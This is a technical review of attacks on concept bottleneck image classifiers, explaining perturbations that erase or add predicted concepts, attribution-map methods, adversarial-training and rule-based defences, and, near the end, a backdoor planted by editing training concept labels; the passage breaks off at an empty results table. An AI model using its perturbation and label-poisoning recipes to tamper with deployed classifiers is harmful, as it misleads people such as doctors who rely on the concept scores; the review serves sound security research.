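# Visual explanations of attacks on concept bottleneck models

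## Concept bottleneck models, attacks on them and maps of image regions

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first scores a list of concepts that people have chosen and named, such as "striped wing" or "bone spur", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They took ordinary image networks, resized one layer to have exactly one unit per concept, and added a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its concept. A person can read the scores to check the grounds for a label. For example, a radiologist can see whether the model scored a bone spur as present before it graded the arthritis. An attacker who changes the scores but not the label makes this check unreliable. Researchers have used several kinds of picture to trace such changes to parts of the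 image.

### The model and its training

Let $x$ be the image. A network $g$ maps it to a vector of concept scores, $\hat c = g(x)$, and a second, usually much smaller network $f$ maps the scores to the label, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. Some later papers swap the two letters. The model is called a bottleneck because $f$ receives information about the image only through $\hat c$.

Many of the experiments use photographs of birds. The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with 312 yes-or-no attributes for things like wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each annotation, and the workers sometimes disagreed about whether a belly was red or rufous, for example. Koh and colleagues replaced these annotations with a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data are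 labelled as having black wings, all crows get that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species have, which left 112 concepts. As a result, the labels describe the species and not the individual photograph. A bird whose tail is behind a branch keeps its tail label, and Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* that male and female mallards share one list of concepts although they look different.

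One of their photographs, of a Bewick's wren, makes a convenient example. Their network $g$ gave "brown crown" a score of 0.9973 and "pointed wings" a score of 0.9980, both correct by the labels. The usual reading counts a concept as present from 0.5 up. Such a score comes out of a sigmoid, a function that squeezes an unbounded number, the logit $\ell$, into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

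A score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and 0.9973 to a logit of about 5.9. To remove the brown crown from the model's output, an attacker therefore has to lower that logit by about 6.

In *joint* training, engineers fit both parts at once by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises a wrong label for photograph $i$, $L_C$ penalises a wrong score for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concepts (0.01 on CUB). In *sequential* training they fit $g$ on the concept labels first and then fit $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. In *independent* training they fit $f$ on the true concept labels, so that $f$ meets the imperfect scores of $g$ only at test time.

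On CUB, Koh and colleagues measured species errors of 19.9% for the joint model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 24.0% for the independent model, against 17.5% for a network of the same architecture that did not use the concept labels. Concept errors were about 3% for all three CBMs. This makes the models look slightly better than they are, because the average concept is absent about nine times out of ten, so a network that always answered "absent" would be wrong on only about 10% of the labels.

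The loss contains no term for position. It falls when $g$ gives wrens a high "brown crown" score, whether $g$ relies on the crown, the back or the general shape of the bird. Because every wren has the same list of concepts, a network that recognised the species from any cue could fill in all 112 scores correctly. Locality is the property that a concept score depends on the image part the concept names and not on other parts. A low concept error does not establish locality, so researchers have to test for it.

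A person can also overwrite a score, which Koh and colleagues call a test-time intervention. If $g$ scored the wren's crown as black, a birdwatcher could enter brown and $f$ would recompute the species. On CUB they replaced related concepts together, such as all the crown colours. In the sequential and joint models $f$ takes logits, so they set a "present" concept to the 95th percentile of its logits over the training data and an "absent" one to the 5th. For parts hidden in the photograph they entered "absent". Accuracy rose substantially only after they corrected several groups, and it rose most in the independent model. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) also criticise existing methods for often needing many corrections per image. A correction shows what $f$ does with a score, but pictures of image regions are needed to study how $g$ arrived at it.

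### Where an attacker can interfere

The most familiar target is the image at test time. The attacker adds a small change $\delta$, called an adversarial perturbation, computed to alter the model's output. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, adapted this to CBMs by asking for the $\delta$ that changes the concepts most while the predicted label stays fixed:

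$$\max_{\delta}\; G\big(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted label}$$

Here $G$ measures how much the concepts differ before and after the attack. In concept erasure, for instance, the attacker tries to push a present concept below the threshold. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A bound on it limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so the perturbation can cover the whole photograph. The attacker keeps the changes too small for a person to notice.

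In a concept-level backdoor, the attacker edits concept and class labels in the training data but leaves the photographs unchanged, so that the trained model outputs the attacker's class whenever a chosen pattern of concepts appears. According to the training formulas, independent training passes the edited concept labels directly to $f$, while in sequential and joint training $f$ receives them only to the extent that $g$ has learned to reproduce them. The edited class labels reach $f$ directly in all three cases.

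An attacker with access to the model's internals can skip both and overwrite $\hat c$. This is the same operation as the birdwatcher's correction, but with a hostile purpose, and again no pixel changes. Since the image and $g$ are unchanged, any map computed from $g$ is identical before and after the attack. With a backdoor, one can at least compare the maps that a clean and a tampered model produce for the same photograph.

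### Four kinds of picture

Papers on these attacks print pictures that look alike but differ considerably in their value as evidence. A *drawn annotation* is a mark that a paper's authors add themselves to show which part of the image a concept name refers to, such as a circle around the wren's crown. It shows readers where a person would look, but it contains no information about the network, since it would look the same whatever the network had learned. It is still valuable for judging a map computed from the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), for example, shows a photograph of a retina with the visible lesions marked, beside a map computed from a network that grades eye disease.

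A *difference image* is a picture of $\delta$, usually with the contrast turned up, because the raw values are close to invisible. It answers where the pixels changed and by how much, and leaves open which of those changes moved the concept score. The usual way of computing $\delta$ widens that gap. Attackers commonly take repeated steps of the form

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

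where $L$ is the loss they want to raise and $\eta$ the step size; Sinha and colleagues generate the perturbed images for their own defence in this way. Since only the sign of the gradient enters, a pixel with a tiny influence on the score moves as far in one step as a pixel with a large one. The difference image can look equally busy over crown, branch and sky even when the crown did most of the work.

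A *concept attribution map*, also known as a saliency map, is a heat map computed from the model. It assigns each pixel a number for its influence on one concept score, or for its share in that score. The map describes how the model treats the photograph only under a particular definition of "influence" or "share", and the definitions differ enough to need formulas.

In a *region test* the experimenter changes, hides or restores one part of the image and measures how the concept score changes. If covering the crown lowers the score for "brown crown" and covering the branch does not, that is fairly direct evidence of locality for this photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues note that altering pixels may produce an unnatural image, so the score may drop only because the training data contained nothing like it. Furby and colleagues, who recommend removing concepts from the input as future work,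 mention a remedy called Remove and Retrain, in which researchers retrain the network on images with the pixels removed. However, the retrained network is not the one the experimenter set out to test.

Koh and colleagues ran an experiment similar to a coarse region test. They cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one kind of place for each species during training and reshuffling the places at test time. The standard network had a species error of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the CBMs, so the bottleneck reduced the dependence on background. But the concept error was about 7%, twice the figure on ordinary CUB. Background pixels probably affected the concept scores to some degree, but the models also trained on different images, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

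### Formulas for attribution

Let $s(x)$ be the output under study, such as the wren's score for "brown crown", and let $x_i$ be one pixel value. (A colour pixel has three of them, and a heat map has to combine the three.) The *plain gradient* map is

$$M_i(x)=\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and measures how fast the score would change if $x_i$ changed by a tiny amount. These maps tend to be speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found a likely reason when they moved an image a short way in a random direction, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. To a person the start and end points looked the same, and the network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives at a single pixel swung widely. This should make one careful with before-and-after pictures of an attack. The gradient maps of the clean and the attacked wren may differ simply because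 the two images differ slightly, and a fair comparison would include a third map, of the wren with random noise of the same size as $\delta$.

Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $s(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output. A confident concept score is close to this flat region, since a sigmoid with output 0.9973 has a slope of only about 0.0027. This hardly matters for a plain gradient map, because the slope scales every pixel's gradient equally and the map has the same pattern whether one differentiates the score or its logit. For methods that combine gradients from several images, the slope varies from image to image, so the choice between score and logit changes the resulting map.

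*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the pixel value:

$$A_i(x)=x_i\,\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea of multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models. If $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, then $w_i x_i$ is what $x_i$ adds to the total. The maps look sharper than plain gradients, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. A pixel with value 0 is also always 0 in the map, so if black has the value 0, a map for "black wing" will leave a perfectly black wing dark however much the score depends on it.

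*Integrated Gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the image with a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, often an all-black one. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from baseline to image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial s\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced images on that line. For the levelling-off function, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the whole of the rise that the plain gradient missed. The result illustrates *completeness*, the property that

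$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=s(x)-s(x')$$

If the baseline scores near zero for "brown crown", the attributions of the pixels in the wren image add up to about 0.997, so the crown's share of the score can be given as a number. The paper recommends checking that the baseline scores near zero. This check has to be repeated for each concept, because a black image may not score low on "black wing". A black baseline also makes the factor $x_i-x'_i$ zero for black pixels, so they receive no attribution, as with gradient times input.

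Completeness fixes the sum of the shares but not how they are distributed. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $s=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley-Shubik, a method from the economics of cost sharing, assigns half to each variable. Both satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between them is somewhat subjective. They prove, however, that among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only Integrated Gradients always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that every uniqueness proof of this sort fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

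*SmoothGrad* attacks the speckle directly. Smilkov and colleagues make $n$ copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average the gradient maps:

$$\hat M_i(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_i(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

*SmoothGrad* reports the best maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies, judged by eye because no ground truth for such maps exists. The averaging also adds some noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in the maps to copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range, and estimates this part at up to 12.62%. An invisible adversarial perturbation is normally far smaller than noise of 10%, so SmoothGrad averages over a neighbourhood that contains both the clean and the attacked image of the wren. Its maps for the two images may therefore look much the same even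 though the concept score has flipped.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) does without gradients in its basic definition. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and hand it back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant:

$$s(x)=\dots=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

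The last sum runs over the pixels. In the basic rule a unit $k$ divides its relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to what each contributed, the activation $a_i$ times the connection weight $w_{ik}$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose $R_k=6$ and two inputs contributed $4$ and $-1$. The denominator is 3, and the inputs receive $8$ and $-2$, which again add up to 6. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the concept and negative relevance as evidence against it. The rule fails when the contributions sum to zero, so practitioners add a small constant to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* gives this "ε-rule" and uses $\varepsilon=1$. With that value, the inputs in the example would receive $6$ and $-1.5$, and a quarter of the relevance would be lost.

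LRP is a family of methods. Bach and colleagues define it by constraints that many rules satisfy, and they give an example of a rule that conserves total relevance but explains poorly, because it gives every input the same sign as the output. Furby and colleagues combine three rules in one network, with different ones for the early, middle and final layers. LRP also violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that meet this requirement. An LRP map, by contrast, may reflect how a network computes its outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants to know, but differences between the LRP maps of a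 clean and a retrained model need not reflect differences in how the two respond to images.

### One concept score or the class

All these formulas accept any output as $s$. Most work on image classifiers takes the score of the predicted class. In a CBM one can equally start from a single concept score $g_j(x)$, and the two maps are related in a simple way. On CUB, Koh and colleagues use a single linear layer for $f$, with a weight $w_{kj}$ from concept $j$ to species $k$. In the versions where that layer takes the logits $\ell_j$, the gradient of the species score is

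$$\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{112} w_{kj}\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The map for "Bewick's wren" is a weighted sum of 112 concept maps, in which strong influences of opposite sign can cancel. Nobody can recover the map for a single concept, such as "brown crown", from this sum.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) computed maps from single concepts to pixels, which often missed the part that the concept names. They also computed attributions from the class to the concepts, which include no image region. Furby and colleagues draw their own class-to-concept attributions as a strip with one segment per concept. For a Baltimore oriole, "white upperparts" had the largest share of the relevance, at 6.04%, and 38 concepts contributed something.

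Even concept-level maps require a choice, because CUB splits an attribute such as crown colour into one yes-or-no concept per colour. Margeloiu and colleagues summarise such a group by averaging its maps, either equally or with more weight on the colours that the model scores highest. The equal average represents an attack on one colour poorly, because it dilutes that colour's map with maps for colours the attacker did not target. The class map is even worse, because the attacker deliberately keeps the label fixed, and the sum over 112 concepts can stay nearly the same while the map for the erased concept changes a great deal.

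## Image changes that erase or add a named concept

Sinha and colleagues devised three attacks that change the predicted concepts while keeping the label fixed, and later papers reuse them under the same names. *Concept erasure* removes concepts that the model had detected. After a successful erasure, the model would still label the photograph "Bewick's wren" but would no longer list a brown crown. *Concept introduction* raises the scores of absent concepts above 0.5, and *concept confounding* combines erasure and introduction.

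Sinha and colleagues open with an X-ray of a knee. The model uses ten medical concepts to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard scale of arthritis severity. The attack makes the value for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone very high but leaves the grade unchanged. They warn that a doctor might prescribe expensive medicine or even operate for a problem that does not exist. They did not test this on doctors, and an attentive one might notice that large spurs do not fit a mild grade.

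### How the perturbation is computed

Each of the three goals is a count. For erasure, the attacker wants as many of the targeted concepts as possible to fall below the threshold:

$$\max_\delta\;\sum_{j\in S}\mathbb 1\big[g_j(x+\delta)<0.5\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of targeted concepts that the model scored as present, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A count does not respond to most tiny changes in the image, so its gradient is useless. Sinha and colleagues work with the scores instead. If $s_y$ is the model's score for the species it currently predicts, the quantity to increase when erasing concept $j$ is

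$$\mathcal L(x)=\alpha\,s_y(x)-\beta\,g_j(x)$$

The first term preserves the predicted species and the second lowers the concept's score. (The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign before the second term, which would strengthen the concept; the minus sign follows from the stated aim.) Each step moves the pixel values by 0.0001 in the direction that increases $\mathcal L$, then brings any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. The loop ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the species changes or the largest pixel change reaches the bound. For introduction and confounding, the loss adds up the scores of all the targeted concepts, and the limit is 5,000 steps. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) describes a variant for models that recognise unfamiliar classes from lists of attributes. It omits the first term because the attack aims only to disrupt the concepts, whether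 or not the class changes.

The loss has no term that confines the changes to the wren's crown. The gradient covers the whole photograph, so if $g$ infers "brown crown" partly from the back or the branch, the attack changes those too. The loss also has no term for the other 111 concepts, so they may change along with the target. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, observed this in a related kind of concept bottleneck model for traffic signs. When they attacked one attribute, such as colour, accuracy for the other attributes also dropped considerably. They attribute this to spurious correlations. In their data diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a network may recognise "white" by the diamond shape. This is plausible, but a perturbation could also damage image features that several attributes share for good reasons,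 and accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Results on birds, knees and digits

Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images from each of three datasets: CUB, the knee X-rays and ConceptMNIST, their own version of a handwritten digit dataset. ConceptMNIST has ten concepts that name the digit and two for curved and straight lines. They skipped images with a wrong label and images with a concept accuracy of 60% or less. The accuracy filter is lenient on CUB, since a network that always predicted "absent" would pass it. For the knee X-rays, where concepts have continuous values, they skipped images with a root mean square error of 0.6 or more. All results are averages over three random seeds.

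They compared joint and sequential training with their own hybrid, which trains only $g$ for the first half of training and both parts for the second. They also ran an ordinary class attack ($\beta = 0$) on the joint model. The CUB results are below. RCL is their defence, Robust Concept Learning.

| Model | Concepts erased | Concepts introduced | Original concepts kept during introduction | Jaccard similarity after confounding |
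|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, ordinary attack | 1% | 8% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 92% | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 97% | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 31% | 95% | 0.25 |
| Joint with RCL | 32% | 13% | 93% | 0.49 |
| Hybrid with RCL | 23% | 23% | 97% | 0.54 |

Sinha and colleagues attacked each concept present in an image separately, with a new perturbation each time. The 66% in the erasure column is therefore the share of concepts that an attacker could remove one at a time, not the share that a single altered photograph loses. The introduction column gives the number of new concepts as a percentage of the original number, so it can exceed 100%, as it did for the joint model on ConceptMNIST (114%).

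The Jaccard similarity compares the set $C$ of concepts present before the attack with the set $C'$ present afterwards:

$$J=\frac{|C\cap C'|}{|C\cup C'|}$$

This measure is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The formula in the paper's appendix is inverted and could never give a value below 1. The appendix also shows that confounding the joint model on CUB erases far more concepts than it adds: 31% of the original concepts remain, and new ones amount to 13% of the original number. A bird with 20 concepts would keep about six and gain two or three.

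The contrast between 66% and 1% is probably exaggerated. The ordinary attack has no target concept, so it should remove about the same share of concepts in the erasure and introduction experiments. But in the introduction experiment it removed 23% of the original concepts (77% remained). The most likely reason is the limit on steps, which was 1,000 in one experiment and 5,000 in the other. Targeting a concept clearly helps the attacker, though perhaps not by a factor of 66. The tables also have no row for random noise of the same size, which would show how many concepts flip without an attack.

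Sinha and colleagues expected the joint model to be the most vulnerable, because joint training gives concepts more opportunity to pick up spurious correlations with the label. The erasure results on CUB fit this expectation. However, they weighted the concept loss at 0.001 in joint training, a tenth of the weight that Koh and colleagues used, and their joint model had a concept error of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for the sequential one. The joint model may have been easier to attack because it had learned its concepts less well. On the knee X-rays the order was reversed under confounding, which moved the average concept value by 1.06 in the sequential model and by 0.57 in the joint one.

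Sinha and colleagues report no introduction rates for the knee X-rays, since every concept there counts as relevant. They count a concept as "erased" if its value moves by more than 2 in either direction, which happened for 62% of concepts in the joint model. An invented bone spur and a hidden one both count towards this figure, so it does not directly measure the opening example either.

### Whether a person could see the change

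The paper describes the perturbations as imperceptible. Its bounds are in an appendix that is included in the preprint but not in the conference version by Sinha and colleagues. For CUB the bound is 0.2. The algorithm keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so a value can change by up to a fifth of the full range, or 51/255. A common bound for colour photographs is 8/255, about 0.03. With a bound of 0.2, an attacker can change a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7. A person would probably notice this on a smooth patch of sky if many pixels changed that much, but the paper doesn't report the average size of the perturbations or any test with viewers.

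The printed settings are not quite consistent. A thousand steps of 0.0001 can move a pixel by at most 0.1, so an erasure run could not reach the bound of 0.2, and a larger bound should make no difference. In the appendix, however, erasure on the joint model rises from 65% at a bound of 0.2 to 99% at 0.4, so at least one of the settings must have been different in the experiments. The bounds for the other two datasets, 30 for the digits and 10 for the knees, make sense only if pixels run from 0 to 255, which contradicts the reset to the range from 0 to 1.

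The 99% figure deserves little weight. Sinha and colleagues say that the changes to images start to become visible as the bound grows. At 0.5, the largest bound they tried on CUB, an attacker could replace any photograph with a plain grey rectangle.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks*, reused the three attacks on CUB with smaller bounds of 4, 8, 16 and 32, presumably out of 255. They measured how well the predicted concepts obey logical rules about which concepts go with each other and with each species. A standard CBM scored 96.3 on clean photographs, 89.2 at a bound of 4, 77.4 at 8, 53.7 at 16 and 39.4 at 32. So the attack still does damage with perturbations smaller than 0.2, but much less at the usual bound of 8 than at 32.

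### What the published pictures contain

Most of the figures in Sinha and colleagues put photographs beside lists of concepts. One shows a photograph of a bird with its original concepts, followed by three attacked versions, each with the list the model then produced and the erased concept in red. Another shows a bird before and after an introduction attack, with the added concepts in red. The appendix repeats these comparisons with bars for the scores instead of lists.

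None of them contains a concept attribution map or marks a region of the image. A reader can see that the list changed and can judge, at printed size, whether the photograph did. Neither the pair nor a difference image made from it shows whether the crown lost its score because of pixels on the crown. That requires a separate calculation that divides the change in score among regions.

The figures also show only successful attacks. For the erasure pictures in the appendix, Sinha and colleagues attacked every concept present and then chose two successful flips at random, so the pictures don't indicate how often the attack works.

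### Training against the attack

Robust Concept Learning is a form of adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model while it learns. In an inner loop, the algorithm perturbs each training photograph so as to raise the concept error, using the sign-of-the-gradient steps from the previous section. In an outer loop it updates the model on the original photograph $x_i$ and the perturbed one $\tilde x_i$ together:

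$$\sum_i\big[\gamma L_Y+\lambda L_C+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}\big],\qquad L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(\tilde x_i),c_{ij}\big)$$

The last term trains $g$ to give the perturbed wren the same concepts as the original. It is meant to address gaps in the training photographs. CUB has many black-winged birds, but not in every size, shape and pose, and an attacker can exploit the missing combinations. The pseudocode computes $L_{\text{adv}}$ from the species label, but the main text computes it from the concepts, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two versions.

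With the defence, erasure on CUB fell from 59% to 23% for the hybrid model and from 66% to 32% for the joint model. The 23% figure comes from the introduction and is doubtful, because the appendix gives 7% for what should be the same experiment, and 12% with twice the bound.

The defended model is also noticeably worse on ordinary photographs. Its species error on CUB is 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the undefended joint model and 0.21 for the undefended hybrid. The concept error rises from 0.11 to 0.18 in the hybrid, a considerable drawback for an engineer who uses a CBM to get a trustworthy list of concepts. The attack rates are not entirely comparable either, because each model faces attacks only on photographs it classifies correctly, so the defended model faces them on fewer photographs.

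On the knee X-rays, erasure fell to 1% and stayed there when the bound doubled from 10 to 20. Sinha and colleagues tried only gradient attacks, so this may be real robustness, or it may mean that the defended network's gradients no longer give a useful direction for the attack. In the second case, an attack that doesn't use gradients could still succeed.

Li and colleagues' results raise further doubt about this kind of defence. They trained CBMs against one perturbation, then tested them on that one and on others. At a bound of 32, concept accuracy on CUB was 85.4% under the familiar perturbation and 80.4% under unfamiliar ones, compared with 97.6% on clean photographs. The trained model's score on their measure of logical consistency was 59.6 under the familiar perturbation and 39.7 under unfamiliar ones. A CBM without adversarial training scored 39.4, so the training had almost no benefit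 for logical consistency under unfamiliar perturbations.

Their own defence leaves the network unchanged and checks its output. They encode rules that link concepts with each other and with species. When predicted concepts break the rules, they switch those concepts on or off until the list complies. At a bound of 32, this kept concept accuracy above 93% for both familiar and unfamiliar perturbations. The method assumes that the predicted species is unaffected, which these attacks guarantee. But because CUB gives every image of a species the same concept labels, a program that takes the species as correct can fill in most of the list without using the photograph. The corrected "brown crown" would then describe Bewick's wrens in general, not what $g$ detected in this one.

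Chen and Zhao accept that an attacker will change some concepts, so they try to protect the label instead by letting nearby combinations of attributes count towards the same class. This does not help a person who reads the concepts. Robustness of either the concepts or the label remains uncommon, according to Sinha and Zhang (2025). Their *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* lists two of the ten designs in its comparison table as robust to perturbations.

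### Changing the class under an unchanged concept list

The attacks so far leave the label unchanged by design, so their success rates do not measure whether a bottleneck makes the label easier or harder to change. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers debating this point have been measuring different things. Sinha and colleagues measured concepts and found them fragile, while Rasheed and colleagues (2024) measured labels and found CBMs more robust than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. These findings can both be true. Zhang and colleagues ran their own tests using images from a generator whose settings they varied. On birds, the CBM changed its label more often than an ordinary classifier did, but only one of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a second dataset, of everyday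 objects and animals, neither model changed its label much.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) describes an attack that does the opposite of concept erasure. It changes the predicted label while keeping every concept score on the same side of 0.5, so the user sees the same list of present and absent concepts beside a different species. Opsahl and Antun attacked a plain CBM, not the paper's hybrid models, which have an extra path around the bottleneck.

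The attack builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method of changing an image in repeated small steps that raise the error on the class. Before each step, the algorithm finds concepts that are close to flipping. In the best runs, these are concepts with a logit between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ (a score between about 0.475 and 0.525). For each one, it finds the pixels whose planned change would push the concept towards the threshold and multiplies those changes by a small negative number such as $-0.1$, so that the pixels change slightly in the opposite direction. If a concept still flips, the attempt counts as a failure.

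The attack is possible because $f$ usually receives the concept scores rather than the yes-or-no list. A concept's score can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 and the concept will still count as present. Suppose $f$ is linear and takes logits, with 112 weights of size 0.5. If each logit shifts by 0.2 in the direction that favours another species, that species' score rises by $112\times0.5\times0.2=11.2$ without any concept having to cross the threshold. If $f$ received only rounded scores, the attack could not succeed, because the same list would always give the same label. Opsahl and Antun tried rounding in a separate experiment on CUB, and the plain CBM's accuracy fell substantially.

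They tested the attack on CUB and on ConceptShapes, a family of artificial datasets that they designed. Each ConceptShapes image contains two shapes, and the class is the pair, for instance "triangle-rectangle". The concepts are properties such as the size of the shapes, their colour and stripes, and in the nine-concept version also the colours and stripes of the upper and lower background. The class determines these concepts with a probability of 98%. The attack succeeded on the following shares of the test images that the model had classified correctly:

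| Dataset | Attack that protects the concepts | Plain PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 classes, 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes, 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The CUB result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Opsahl and Antun report that none of their models learned the CUB concepts properly: about half of the test images had 15 or more wrong concepts, roughly what they would expect from guessing. If the scores did not track the concepts, it is not very surprising that the label can change while the scores stay much the same. In ConceptShapes the models did learn the concepts, and there the special precautions added only about four percentage points to plain PGD. The 31.4% is perhaps more interesting, because it means that even an attacker who ignored the concepts could often change the class and leave the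 list intact. The ConceptShapes concepts never name the shapes, so any direct information about a triangle has to reach $f$ through small variations in scores for things like colour and stripes.

On CUB the alterations are certainly small. The best runs used at most 300 steps of 0.000075, so no pixel value could change by more than 0.0225. That is less than 8/255 and about a ninth of the bound in the erasure experiments. On ConceptShapes the corresponding limit is 0.8 (800 steps of 0.001), which rules out very little, although a run stops as soon as the class changes. Opsahl and Antun say that the altered images look identical to the originals, but they report no measurements of the changes.

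Opsahl and Antun illustrate the attack by contrasting the predictions for the original and perturbed images, and their caption does not link the change to any particular part of the image. The algorithm computes a mask that determines, for every pixel, which changes to reverse. Displayed as an image, this mask would be a poor guide to where a concept is, because it covers only the concepts near the threshold, merges them, and keeps only the sign of each gradient. ConceptShapes would be well suited to a proper region test, since "stripes in the upper background" refers to a known half of the image, but they did not use it that way.

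## A backdoor in the concept labels and the picture drawn to explain it

The attacks in the previous section change the photograph but not the trained model. In a concept-level backdoor attack, the attacker edits the training labels, so the model learns a hidden association when the engineers train it. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe two such attacks, CAT (concept-level backdoor attack) and CAT+. They revised the preprint in 2025 and later published a journal version under the same title (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Both versions contain a figure that is supposed to align the attack with a photograph, and how much it can show depends on where the attack takes place.

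### How edited labels plant the association

Each training example consists of a photograph $x_i$, its list of concept labels $c_i$ and its class label $y_i$. The attacker picks a set of concepts, gives each of them a fixed value, and calls this pattern the trigger $\tilde c$. In a share $p$ of the training examples, all taken from other classes than the attacker's target, the attacker then makes the replacement

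$$(x_i,\;c_i,\;y_i)\;\rightarrow\;(x_i,\;c_i\oplus\tilde c,\;y_{\text{target}})$$

where $\oplus$ overwrites the trigger concepts and leaves the rest of the list alone. For the Bewick's wren, this means a list with up to 20 wrong entries and a new species label, beside the same photograph as before. In most of the experiments the target is class 0, presumably the black-footed albatross, the first species on CUB's list. CAT and CAT+ differ in how they select the trigger.

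The engineers train on the mixture without knowing about the edits. If the attack works, $f$ learns to map this pattern of concepts to "albatross", and the model behaves almost normally when the pattern is absent.

Lai and colleagues use joint training, so $f$ can learn the pattern only to the extent that $g$ reproduces it. But the attacker picks the photographs at random, so $g$ has no general visual cue for which photographs of wrens should have the trigger. It probably reproduces the trigger by memorising individual training photographs, which a large network can easily do with a few thousand images. The paper gives no figure for how often $g$ reproduces the trigger on the poisoned photographs, so this is a guess.

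### Success rates and target classes

In the bird model, $g$ is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and $f$ is a small network with one hidden layer. The model uses 116 concepts, and the trigger covers 20 of them. A second set of experiments uses Animals with Attributes (AwA), which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts, 17 of which are in the trigger.

To measure the attack, Lai and colleagues run $g$ on every test photograph outside the target class, write the trigger into the resulting concept scores, and pass them to $f$. The attack success rate is the share of these photographs that $f$ assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

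| Dataset and share poisoned | Clean accuracy, CAT | Clean accuracy, CAT+ | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ | Success, random trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
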